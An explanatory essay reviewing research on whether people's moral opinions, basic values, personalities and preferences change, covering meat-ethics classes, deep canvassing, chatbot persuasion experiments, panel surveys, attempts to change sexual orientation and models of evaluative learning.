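Green replied that the literature was too large and varied for the usual methods, and that any such analysis involves judgement calls. David Reinstein (2025), in *Can we do useful meta-analysis?*, sympathises with him but points out that showing an effect is small is different from lacking the evidence to tell how large it is. The criticisms make the exact figure of 0.07 harder to trust, but they give little reason to think the team overlooked a large effect from the typical leaflet or video.

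People's intentions are a poor guide to what they will eat. In Rethink Priorities' *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (2021), a 20-minute film greatly changed how much meat people intended to eat but not how much they ate. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* reports two smaller studies in which short videos did change real meal choices, though the effect was weaker in the larger study, which had 102 people.

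One reason for the gap may be that arguments don't change how much people like the taste of meat. *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (2025) reports on 101 people who discussed eating meat with ChatGPT. Afterwards they felt less committed to eating it and less convinced that it is necessary or natural, but they thought it just as nice as before. Similarly, each time Ruth sees lamb on a menu, her new opinion competes with a liking that the arguments haven't weakened.

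### Stories on the doorstep

Political campaigners have found that people rarely change their minds when a stranger argues with them. In deep canvassing, which activists in Los Angeles developed, the canvasser spends much of the conversation listening. If a canvasser came to Ruth's door, he might begin by asking her to rate, from 0 to 10, her support for state help for immigrants who entered illegally, and to explain her rating. He would not correct or criticise her answer. He would then tell her about an immigrant he knows, or about himself if he is one, and ask whether she knows any immigrants. Next he would ask about a time when she was in trouble and someone helped her. He would answer her objections only after this, and finish by asking her to rate her support again and say whether anything had changed.

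In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported the first successful randomized trial of the method, in which canvassers tried to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers spoke to 501 voters in South Florida for about ten minutes each, about either this prejudice or an unrelated subject. They asked voters in the first group to recall being judged for being different. These voters became less prejudiced, and the change lasted at least three months. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after seeing opposing arguments.

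The conversations contained stories, sympathetic listening and plain information, and any of these might have been responsible. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, therefore tested two versions of a conversation about unauthorised immigrants. In the full version, canvassers gave arguments and exchanged stories with voters without judging them. The other left out only this exchange. Arguments alone had no detectable effect on prejudice or policy views. The full version reduced hostility by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months.

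Two further experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, had effects of 0.08 and 0.04, with the smaller effect coming from telephone conversations. In one of them, canvassers also changed attitudes when they only shared other people's stories from a video, so voters don't have to draw a parallel with their own lives. Across all three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters.

Kalla and Broockman think that people resist arguments because giving in would mean admitting a mistake, and that a story told by someone who isn't judging them is less threatening. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it. The effect is also very small, about the same as the average for the meat studies, and it is a change in survey answers. It is still larger than the average persuasive effect of campaign contact in American general elections, which an earlier review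 by the same two researchers put at roughly zero.

Deep canvassing hasn't worked equally well on every subject. An early trial of long conversations about abortion found no effect on attitudes. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* reports a trial of a more tailored approach, in which 52 canvassers for the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood spoke with 1,034 voters. They listened for the moral values each voter expressed, such as freedom or compassion, then argued in terms of those values. Voters became much more interested in taking action, but there was only some evidence that their views on policy changed. The canvassers may have mostly encouraged people who already agreed with them, which would explain both results.

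The change can also be short-lived. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) describes a trial in which canvassers argued for putting fewer people in jail. Half of the conversations openly addressed racism in the justice system. Support for the policies rose in both groups and was still higher a week later, but little of the effect remained after six months or once voters had heard an opposing message.

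### Conversations with a chatbot

Chatbots let researchers run the same kind of experiment with far more people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes in which an AI model tried to persuade them. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to imitate deep canvassing shifted opinion less than either.

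This appears to contradict the finding that arguments alone don't work, but the chatbots had an easier audience. The participants had agreed to take part for money, and many of the issues were less heated than immigration. They also gave their second rating straight away, whereas Kalla and Broockman's voters answered surveys over the following months. And a chatbot can't exchange stories as a canvasser does, because it has no immigrant neighbours or relatives to talk about.

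Most of the shift wears off within a month. In the British study, between 36 and 42 percent of one model's effect remained after a month. The effect also faded in a study before the 2024 American presidential election, in which more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

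Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a longer follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and recontacted 2,782 of the participants five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something unrelated, but the researchers detected no difference when they offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later.

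The models' advantage came from the number of factual claims they made, about 37 per conversation. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. Someone who changes her mind after hearing so many arguments may be no better informed than before.

Changing someone's opinion is also rather different from getting them to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were no better than the rest at getting signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst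 for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

The same may have happened in the classes on meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students already thought eating meat was wrong, and that the class prompted them to make a plan, such as ordering the vegetarian dish at lunch the next day. This would help explain why students' opinions predicted their purchases so poorly. Ruth already has doubts about lamb, so deciding what to cook on Sunday might help her more than another argument would.

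### Can a chatbot change someone's moral principles?

Conversation may be able to change people's general way of deciding what is right, though perhaps less easily than their view of a particular policy. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas and, a week later, discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from whatever would do the most good overall. After the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how much they leaned towards consequences, in the direction each chatbot had argued for. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

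These effects are large, and we would expect them if participants had adopted a new principle. But participants had discussed the same dilemmas with the chatbot, so in the final session they may have been repeating the conclusions they reached then. New dilemmas would have better tested whether their principles had changed. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the chatbots influenced how people evaluated social policies, which is some evidence that the effect extends beyond the dilemmas.

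*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for a lower rating if theirs was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for a higher one if it was below. For acts that people had judged harshly, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings stayed about the same when the conversations avoided morality.

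Extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people answer again, even without a chatbot, but the researchers report that extra analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the change. Even so, the effects are much smaller in the comparison with the neutral conversations than in the before-and-after figures they emphasise. At two weeks, the difference from the neutral conversations was only just statistically significant, after they removed two outliers. The chatbot also had no consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers, which is odd if participants had come to see the acts differently.

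### Do people who think more about ethics behave better?

All these conversations were short. Years of reflection might achieve more, and professional ethicists are the obvious people to study because they think about right and wrong for a living. In a survey published in 2014, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that 60 percent of ethics professors in five American states considered it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 percent of the professors outside philosophy, and that difference could be due to chance.

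The two philosophers also checked voting records and sent professors emails that appeared to come from students, to see who would reply. On the whole, ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues.

In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on the great majority of issues, and that ethicists had more lenient opinions on some issues. Meat was the exception, as ethicists held stricter views about eating it and reported eating less of it than other professors did.

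Such surveys can't show what ethicists would have been like if they hadn't studied ethics. Perhaps the subject attracts people who find it hard to behave well, and studying it brings their behavior up to average. Schwitzgebel and colleagues mention two other possibilities. Ethicists may take their standards from the people around them, most of whom aren't ethicists, or philosophy may have changed them as much as it was going to while they were still students. Another possible explanation is that practice in moral reasoning makes people better at justifying what they were going to do anyway.

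Argument has its best record on eating meat, probably because of the topic itself. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose it partly because they expected Californian students' opinions about it to be unstable, and because anyone who is persuaded has an obvious way to act several times a day. It is much less obvious how to act on a resolution to be kinder or more honest. The results with meat are therefore likely to overstate how much a class would change people's conduct in general.

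### Moral conviction

Some opinions resist argument because people regard them as matters of right and wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls such an opinion a moral conviction. She measures moral conviction by asking people how closely their position on an issue connects to their core moral beliefs, and she distinguishes it from how extreme or important the opinion is. Two people might oppose a tax equally strongly, one because it would ruin her business and the other because she thinks taxation is theft. Only the second has a moral conviction about the tax, and an offer of compensation would probably do less to change her mind.

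In 2005, Skitka and her colleagues reported that people with stronger moral convictions about an issue wanted to keep a greater distance from anyone who disagreed, even after allowing for how strongly they held the opinion. In a later experiment, researchers led students who opposed torture to believe that most of the others in their discussion group supported it. The more their opposition was a matter of moral conviction, the less likely they were to go along with the group.

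They were resisting a majority, though, and a good moral argument might have had more success. In 2019 Andrew Luttrell and his colleagues found that moral arguments against people's opinions persuaded them more than practical ones if those opinions rested on moral concerns, while practical arguments worked better on everyone else. That fits the canvassers' decision to listen for voters' values before talking about abortion. If Ruth's view about immigrants comes from a belief that rules should apply equally to everyone, figures about the taxes immigrants pay may not interest her, but a case in which the rules were applied unfairly might.

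### Judgements that people can't explain

People sometimes keep a moral judgement after giving up every reason they can think of for it. Around 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues interviewed students about a fictional brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. The interviewer reminded those who mentioned the risk of a disabled child about the contraception, and those who mentioned emotional harm that there was none. Many gave up one reason after another but kept their verdict, and some said they just knew it was wrong and couldn't explain why.

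Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He took it as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards. On this view, the students resembled those who refused juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach. Haidt's team included a version of that test in the same interviews. If moral judgements work like this, refuting someone's reasons will rarely change her mind, because she never relied on them.

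Critics reply that the students did have reasons. In 2015 Edward Royzman and his colleagues asked people whether they believed that Julie and Mark would come to no harm, and many did not. Once the researchers accounted for these doubts and for people's other moral objections, hardly anyone condemned the siblings without a reason. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson adds that a reckless act can be wrong even if it turns out well. Someone who drives home drunk has done wrong even if she hits nobody, and Julie and Mark couldn't have known that they would be fine.

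Cillian McHugh and his colleagues have since defended Haidt's interpretation. In their experiments, people who agreed that the siblings' behaviour was harmful often hadn't mentioned harm until the researchers suggested it, and many didn't object to other activities that carry a risk of harm. They may have accepted a convenient reason after making their judgement. But a reason can influence a judgement even if people don't apply it consistently, and people are often poor at putting their reasons into words.

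The disagreement affects what we can conclude when an argument fails to change someone's mind. If an interviewer stipulates that nobody gets hurt but gives no evidence, a sceptical listener can sensibly keep her opinion. Ruth might likewise say that helping immigrants costs too much, and not change her mind when someone proves that it is cheap, because her real reason is that she expects more people would then cross the border illegally. Her opinion would look immune to reflection, although nobody had given her evidence about the belief behind it.

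## Do basic values change over a life, and can people choose to change them?

Ruth's opinion about immigrants concerns a single policy, but it may come from a more general outlook, such as caring more about order than about the welfare of strangers. The canvassers and chatbots had only minutes to change people's minds, but an outlook like this could change over decades. Psychologists call such outlooks basic values, and usually measure them by asking people how important various goals are as guiding principles in their lives.

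Most of this research uses a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) lists its ten values, which fall into four groups. Self-transcendence includes benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature). Its opposite, self-enhancement, includes power and achievement. Openness to change includes self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and stimulation (novelty and excitement). Its opposite, conservation, includes security, conformity and tradition. The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

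Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones across from each other. Someone who pursues power will often have to neglect their friends, so power is opposite benevolence. If one value becomes more important to a person, its neighbours should tend to rise too, while the values across the circle fall. Researchers can use this pattern to check whether a person's values have really changed or only one answer has.

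### Do people update their opinions or return to old ones?

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of how people change. It uses data from the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, which interviewed several groups of adults three times each, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. In the active updating model, a person adjusts her opinion in response to events, and the adjusted opinion becomes her new starting point. In the settled dispositions model, a person forms a leaning early in life and returns to it after events temporarily push her away.

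Two interviews can't distinguish the models, because both allow her answer to change. Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a statement as 2 out of 7 in the first interview and 6 in the second. If she has updated, the best guess for her third answer is 6. If she has a settled leaning, her first two answers are equally good evidence of what it is, so the best guess is their average, 4. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight the second answer deserves. Leaving out a constant and an adjustment for how erratic people's answers are, their equation is:

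predicted third answer = φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer

The settled model fits best when φ is 0.5, and a φ closer to 1 is evidence of updating. If φ were 0.6, the prediction for this woman would be 4.4.

With yes-or-no questions, the order of people's answers can help distinguish settled leanings from updating. Suppose 300 people are interviewed three times, and each gives one answer twice and the other once. If they all have settled leanings, the odd answer is a temporary departure that is equally likely at any interview, so about 100 people should give it first, 100 second and 100 third. If they are updating, the odd answer should rarely come second, because they would have to change their minds and then change them back.

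One survey question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. The settled model predicts that half of them, about 129, would give the new answer again at the third, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change. This is probably an underestimate, because the figure of 129 assumes that nobody changed their mind for good. If 37 people had done so and the other 220 had split evenly, the total would also have been 147, and 37 people are still less than 2 percent of the sample.

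This question showed more updating than most. Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 measures of opinions and habits and found no evidence of updating in about 40 percent of them. For most of the others, φ was only slightly above 0.5. Where updating differed consistently by age, younger people usually updated more, but older people updated more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children.

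In the exceptions, something outside the person tended to sustain the change. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there who expect her to keep coming. Answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed updating, in years when leading politicians were publicly endorsing same-sex marriage. Public opinion on legalising marijuana changed a lot too, but mostly because younger people were replacing older ones.

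In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed the three groups separately, which gave 536 sets of data from the same 183 measures. Their method also took account of people who changed their answer only at the last interview. The settled model fitted better in 71 percent of the sets and the updating model in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in all three groups for only three measures: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. It is reassuring that the method classified gun ownership as updating, since a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

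The interviewers weren't trying to change anybody's mind, so these results don't show that opinions resist deliberate effort. The tests can also miss a change if everyone moves in the same direction, and four years may be too short to detect a slow drift.

### Longer surveys find small changes

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, looked for slower changes in six surveys from five countries that had followed people for much longer. Across 428 measures of attitudes and values, Lersch found lasting changes as people moved through life, but they were small compared with the stable differences between people. People's answers also fluctuated a good deal from year to year, as the settled model predicts.

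In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue that the two sides disagreed because they asked whether people change instead of how much. They analysed 609 questions from seven surveys and found that change is common but generally small. This seems the best summary of the dispute. If Ruth and her neighbour differ by four points on immigration at 30, both may have moved slightly by 60, but probably not enough to swap places.

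*Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) found that major life events typically had little effect on people's politics. The study used 40 political measures from Germany, Switzerland and Britain, and covered six events: marrying, having a first child, the end of a marriage, starting work, becoming unemployed and retiring. It compared how people's views changed after each event with how the views of similar people changed over the same period without it. The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

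An average this small could hide larger changes that cancel out, for instance if parenthood made some people more conservative and others more liberal. Among the exceptions, starting work shifted answers to two questions about immigrants and foreigners by 0.08 to 0.10. When views on immigration changed, they usually became more conservative. On the question about opportunities for foreigners, people with little or moderate interest in politics changed their answers, while those with the most interest did not.

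### What wars, schooling and experiments do to values

Basic values might respond to major events differently from political opinions. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies that had measured values at least twice. These included studies of deliberate attempts to change values and studies that followed people over time without any particular event. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. A dash means there were too few studies or no statistically significant result.

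| What happened | Conservation | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War or terrorism | 0.94 | – | – | – |
| Regional economic change | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Education | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Emigration | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | – |
| Passage of time | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Directed intervention | – | – | 0.50 | 0.51 |

These numbers are hard to interpret because it's often unclear from the results whether a value became more or less important. Time had a positive effect on all four groups of values, yet groups on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle shouldn't rise together. Pop and David looked for any kind of change, so their figures may mostly reflect how far values moved in either direction. If so, even random variation in people's answers would produce a positive average.

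Comparing the rows is somewhat safer. Education was associated with no more change than the passage of time, so students' values might have changed as much if they had never enrolled. War and terrorism had the largest effect, and Pop and David suggest that people come to appreciate security and tradition after losing them. But this figure comes from only three samples, which mixed children with adults. Directed interventions were associated with more change than time alone in both groups of values with results, self-transcendence and self-enhancement. But those results come from only six and three samples respectively, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true advantage could be zero.

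The interventions are often very short. In one experiment that Russo and colleagues describe, students ranked their values and then saw a made-up ranking, supposedly from their peers, that put a particular group of values first. The students compared the two rankings, read a short essay about why those values matter and wrote about why their peers might hold them. They then rated those values as more important and the opposite ones as less important, as Schwartz's theory predicts.

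Sharon Arieli and her colleagues designed a half-hour exercise to make students care more about others. The students read evidence that people are kinder than most of us think, checked off kind things they had done on a list, and wrote about one such occasion. They then wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that helping others is important. A comparison group did similar exercises about personality. The first group came to rate self-transcendence about half a standard deviation higher in importance. In a second experiment, students who had done the exercise were also more likely to act helpfully, which makes it less likely that they were just saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

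Experimenters have tried to change people's values by showing teenagers scenes from the film *Into the Wild*, asking people to imagine their own deaths, or having students list their reasons for holding a value. The theory behind listing reasons is that people pick up widely shared values without ever needing to defend them, so having to find reasons can change how important those values seem. But rehearsing reasons can also protect a value. After reading an attack on equality, students who had first considered arguments about it still rated it as more important than a comparison group did.

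Russo and colleagues found 25 experiments of these kinds, but only two checked whether the change lasted. In Arieli's experiment, students still rated self-transcendence 0.43 standard deviations higher after four weeks. In the other, in Japan, people imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. Three months later, the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. With so many values tested, a few increases might have lasted by chance.

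The review suggests that adapting to a new situation may be the most powerful way to change values, because the largest effects came from an experiment in which four people spent 180 days in a simulated space station. With so few participants and no comparison group, this is little more than an anecdote. Their concern for the welfare of people in general fell while their concern for those close to them rose, as we might expect after six months of confinement together.

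### Values that don't fit together

A person's values might be easier to change if they conflict with each other. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 7,126 young people in 13 samples from seven cultures. The samples' average ages at the start ranged from 6 to 18, and participants reported their values two to six times. The researchers measured how well each participant's first answers matched Schwartz's circle and how well they matched the typical pattern in that participant's sample. Someone who gives the highest rating to both power and benevolence, for example, matches the circle poorly.

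Young people with less coherent values later changed more, whatever their age. A mismatch with the sample's own pattern of values predicted change better than a mismatch with Schwartz's theory. Perhaps conflicting values change because a child keeps having to choose between them. Or a child may answer carelessly, which would make her values look incoherent the first time and different the next, even if they hadn't changed.

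### Choosing to change one's own personality

In nearly all these experiments, researchers chose which values to change. Studies of people who set out to change their own values are much harder to find. One reason, according to Russo and colleagues, is that people are generally satisfied with their values and don't want to change them. This makes sense, because a person who thinks tradition matters will usually think it is right that it matters to her.

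People are less satisfied with their personalities. Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, report that most people want to change some of their traits. Traits describe how a person tends to feel and behave, not what she considers important, so they are only an indirect guide to values. But researchers can use them to study people who are trying to change something general about themselves. Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn (2024), in *A systematic review of volitional personality change research*, define volitional personality change as self-directed change towards a person's own goals.

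Wanting to change is often not enough. In *You Have to Follow Through*, Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018) tracked students for 15 weeks and let them choose weekly challenges matched to the trait they wanted. A shy student might agree to say hello to a stranger in a shop. Students who completed more challenges changed more, but accepting challenges alone did not help. This suggests that practice matters more than resolve, though students who were already becoming more outgoing may have found the challenges easier to complete.

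In 2021 Mirjam Stieger and her colleagues reported the largest randomized trial of such a programme, in which 1,523 people each chose a trait to change and used a smartphone app for three months. Those who wanted to increase a trait reported an increase of 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted to decrease one reported a decrease of 0.58. Their friends, relatives and partners reported a smaller increase, of 0.35, and no significant decrease. The changes were still present three months after the programme ended.

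The gap between 0.52 and 0.35 suggests that some of the reported change was in how people saw themselves. Someone who has spent three months trying to be more sociable has good reason to want to believe it worked. But friends see only part of a person's life and may miss a change that is mainly in how the person feels, such as worrying less.

Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion*, tried another way to get around self-report. They gave 165 adults aged 19 to 78 an eight-week course with exercises in handling stress and dealing with other people. Besides questionnaires, participants took a timed sorting test, which measures how readily people associate themselves with a trait. The questionnaires showed participants becoming calmer and more extraverted, but the timed test showed a change only in extraversion. Older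 participants changed as much as younger ones. However, this analysis didn't compare participants with the people still waiting to take the course, so some participants might have changed without it.

### Attempts to change sexual orientation

People in these programmes usually wanted to be a little calmer or more outgoing. Many gay and bisexual people have tried to change something much deeper, their sexual orientation, often for years and out of fear of losing their families or faith. Being gay is not an illness and needs no treatment, but these attempts are among the best evidence on whether a strong enough wish can change a preference.

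For a 2015 paper, John Dehlin and his colleagues surveyed 1,612 current and former Mormons who had experienced same-sex attraction. Few groups can have been more motivated to change it. At least 73 percent of the men and 43 percent of the women had tried, through prayer, fasting, therapy and support groups. Almost none said they had become heterosexual.

Therapists have also tried to change sexual attraction by conditioning. In the 1960s and 1970s, some showed men erotic pictures of other men and paired the pictures with electric shocks or drugs that caused nausea. A few sessions of conditioning can replace a taste for saccharin with aversion, but sexual attraction seems more resistant. In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed research published since 1960 on these and other methods. Some participants became less physically aroused by all kinds of sexual material,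 but they continued to feel attracted to their own sex. There was no sound evidence that they became more attracted to the other sex, and few studies gave strong evidence that changes in the laboratory carried over into daily life.

The task force concluded that attempts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to succeed, but noted that some people had changed how they described themselves or whether they acted on their attractions. This is Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing. A man may decide that his faith matters more to him than a relationship and live celibately for decades, but still be attracted to men.

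The best-known evidence on the other side came from Robert Spitzer, an American psychiatrist who had helped remove homosexuality from his profession's list of mental disorders in 1973. In 2003, he published telephone interviews with 143 men and 57 women who said that therapy or religious programmes had made them more heterosexual. Most said they had gone from being mainly or only attracted to their own sex to being mainly or only attracted to the other.

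Spitzer had accepted only people who reported a change lasting at least five years, so his interviews could not show how often such attempts fail. Many participants came through organisations that promoted the therapy, and most had spoken publicly in favour of it. They also had to recall how they had felt before treatment, which had often begun many years earlier. In 2012 Spitzer withdrew his conclusion. He wrote that he had no way of knowing whether the participants were lying or deceiving themselves, and he apologised to gay people who had wasted time and energy on such therapy because of his study. The journal published his letter but did not retract the paper.

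Attempts to change orientation may also do harm. In 2021 Amy Przeworski and her colleagues reviewed the research again and found no good evidence of benefit, but many reports of depression, self-hatred and suicidal thoughts. In an American survey published in 2020, John Blosnich and his colleagues found that people who had been through such attempts had nearly twice the odds of ever having considered suicide, after allowing for abuse and other adversity in childhood. Some of these people may have been suicidal before anyone tried to change them, and the survey left out anyone who now identified as heterosexual. We therefore can't tell from the survey how much of the distress the attempts caused, but even a modest risk of harm is too much for a treatment that doesn't work.

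Attraction can still change. The psychologist Lisa Diamond followed 79 lesbian, bisexual and unlabelled women for ten years, and two thirds changed the label they used for themselves at least once. Some also reported changes in whom they were attracted to. The women weren't in treatment to change their orientation, and many were surprised by the changes.

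## Why do some evaluations answer to beliefs and others only to experience?

Years of trying changed almost nobody's sexual orientation, while a single class on the ethics of meat changed what some students bought for lunch. Effort therefore doesn't determine which evaluations (reactions for or against something) change. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and disagree mainly about whether people learn to like and dislike things in one way or in several. They have mostly tested these explanations on invented groups and made-up medicines, so we can learn more from the results about Ruth's tastes and fears than about her politics.

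### Links and statements

Someone who often reads about aspirin and headaches could learn to associate aspirin with headaches, and also learn that aspirin relieves them. Gawronski and Bodenhausen, in *Evaluative Conditioning from the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*, argue that people learn both, by separate processes. Associative learning links things that occur together, regardless of how they are related. Propositional learning produces beliefs about how they are related, and depends on whether the person thinks those beliefs are true.

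The link should make aspirin seem slightly unpleasant, while the statement should make it welcome. The model predicts that links will affect people's quick reactions even when their considered opinions follow the statements. Researchers measure quick reactions with timed tests such as the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures using two keys. Someone who prefers flowers to insects will usually sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words.

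Hu, Gawronski and Balas showed people medicines next to pictures of good or bad health, and told them whether each medicine caused or prevented the condition shown. When asked, people preferred medicines that prevented bad conditions to those that prevented good ones. In a timed test, they reacted more favorably to medicines that had appeared next to good health, even if those medicines prevented it. But in a third experiment, people's reactions in the timed test depended on what the medicines did, which the model has trouble explaining.

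In another study, the same researchers created likes and dislikes by pairing. They then showed half of the participants the opposite pairings and only told the other half that the pairings would be reversed. Both methods reversed what people said they liked, but only the real pairings reversed their quick reactions.

Gawronski and Bodenhausen also describe a result that contradicted their prediction. Participants read good and bad statements about four people and learned immediately whether each was true. Their quick reactions followed the true statements, even when most of what they had read pointed the other way. When the corrections came later, quick reactions changed less than considered opinions. A prompt correction may therefore prevent a reaction from forming. Such correction doesn't seem to work for nausea, since Bernstein's chemotherapy patients knew what was making them sick and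 developed aversions anyway.

The model also implies that some facts will change an evaluation more than others. Denying a thought can leave the link between two ideas intact or even strengthen it, because the denial brings both to mind again. Affirming something different can create a new link. On this view, Ruth would do better to think that spiders are useful than to keep telling herself that they aren't dangerous.

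In *Propositional Models of Evaluative Conditioning*, the psychologist Jan De Houwer argues that pairing two things changes how much people like them only because people form propositions about the pairing. *Attitudes beyond associations* explains that a proposition specifies how events are related and can be true or false, whereas an association only connects them. If De Houwer is right, describing a pairing should be able to produce the same liking as experiencing it, and how the things are related should matter. Kurdi, Morris and Cushman, in *Implicit Evaluations Reflect Causal Information*, support the second prediction with an experiment on 1,082 people. Participants watched a machine dispense rewards when certain objects activated it, while other objects were merely present. Their quick reactions depended on which objects had caused the rewards.

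This view can explain in two ways why some evaluations seem not to change in response to facts. First, the fact may not contradict the proposition behind the reaction. "This face came before shocks" is still true after the shocks have stopped, so people can go on disliking the face. Second, a person may reject a proposition but still remember it. Under time pressure, she might recall that a medicine had something to do with eczema but forget that the medicine prevents it.

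Such explanations are hard to test, because a theorist can always suppose that a persistent reaction comes from a half-remembered proposition. Gawronski and Bodenhausen can similarly use affirmation to explain a quick change after verbal instructions. Taste aversion is harder for De Houwer's view to explain. Rats learn to avoid a taste even if they become ill under anaesthetic, when they are presumably not forming propositions about the illness. De Houwer could reply that his theory is about what people like, but then it wouldn't explain Ruth's reaction to prawns.

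### Values that people compute and values they store

A third explanation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) describes two ways of estimating what an action is worth. A model-based learner works out what the action will lead to and how good that would be. A model-free learner stores a single number for the action, based on past rewards, and keeps no record of what the rewards were.

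Suppose that Ruth turns left outside the station every morning to buy an almond croissant, which is worth 10 to her on some arbitrary scale. If she turned right she could get a cup of tea worth 4. One evening a neighbour tells her that the bakery has a new owner and the croissants are now inedible, so they are worth 0. If she computes the value of turning left, it drops to 0 at once, and she goes right the next morning. A stored value changes only when she turns left again and finds out what she gets:

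new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward − old value)

The 0.3 is the learning rate, which sets how much one experience counts. The stored value of turning left falls from 10 to 7 after one bad croissant, to 4.9 after two and to about 3.4 after three, when it first drops below the value of the tea. If she never turns left again, the value stays at 10. The same arithmetic could explain why she still dislikes prawns. If she has stored a value of −10 for eating them and never eats another, that value can't change.

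*Model-free and model-based learning processes* (Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji, 2019) tested this division with two invented groups, Laapians and Niffians. For one set of participants, choosing a Laapian led to a horizontal bar and a gain of five points, while choosing a Niffian led to a vertical bar and a loss of five. After 20 choices, some participants saw the bars without the groups, with the points reversed. From the two phases together, they could infer that choosing a Laapian would now lead to a loss.

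Participants worked this out. Their stated preferences shifted by 1.22 standard deviations compared with people who had seen only the first phase. Their quick reactions shifted by only 0.09, which could easily be chance, and showing the reversed bars 40 times instead of 20 made no difference. But when other participants kept choosing between Laapians and Niffians under the reversed rules, their quick reactions shifted by 0.42. So quick reactions could change, but apparently only through new choices and their results.

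Automatic reactions can respond to new facts even when stated preferences don't. In the shock experiments, news that the shocks were over stopped people sweating but didn't change their stated dislike. Stored values can also affect what people say. In *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition*, participants chose between financial advisers, and their stated attitudes reflected past rewards as well as what each adviser could now do for them.

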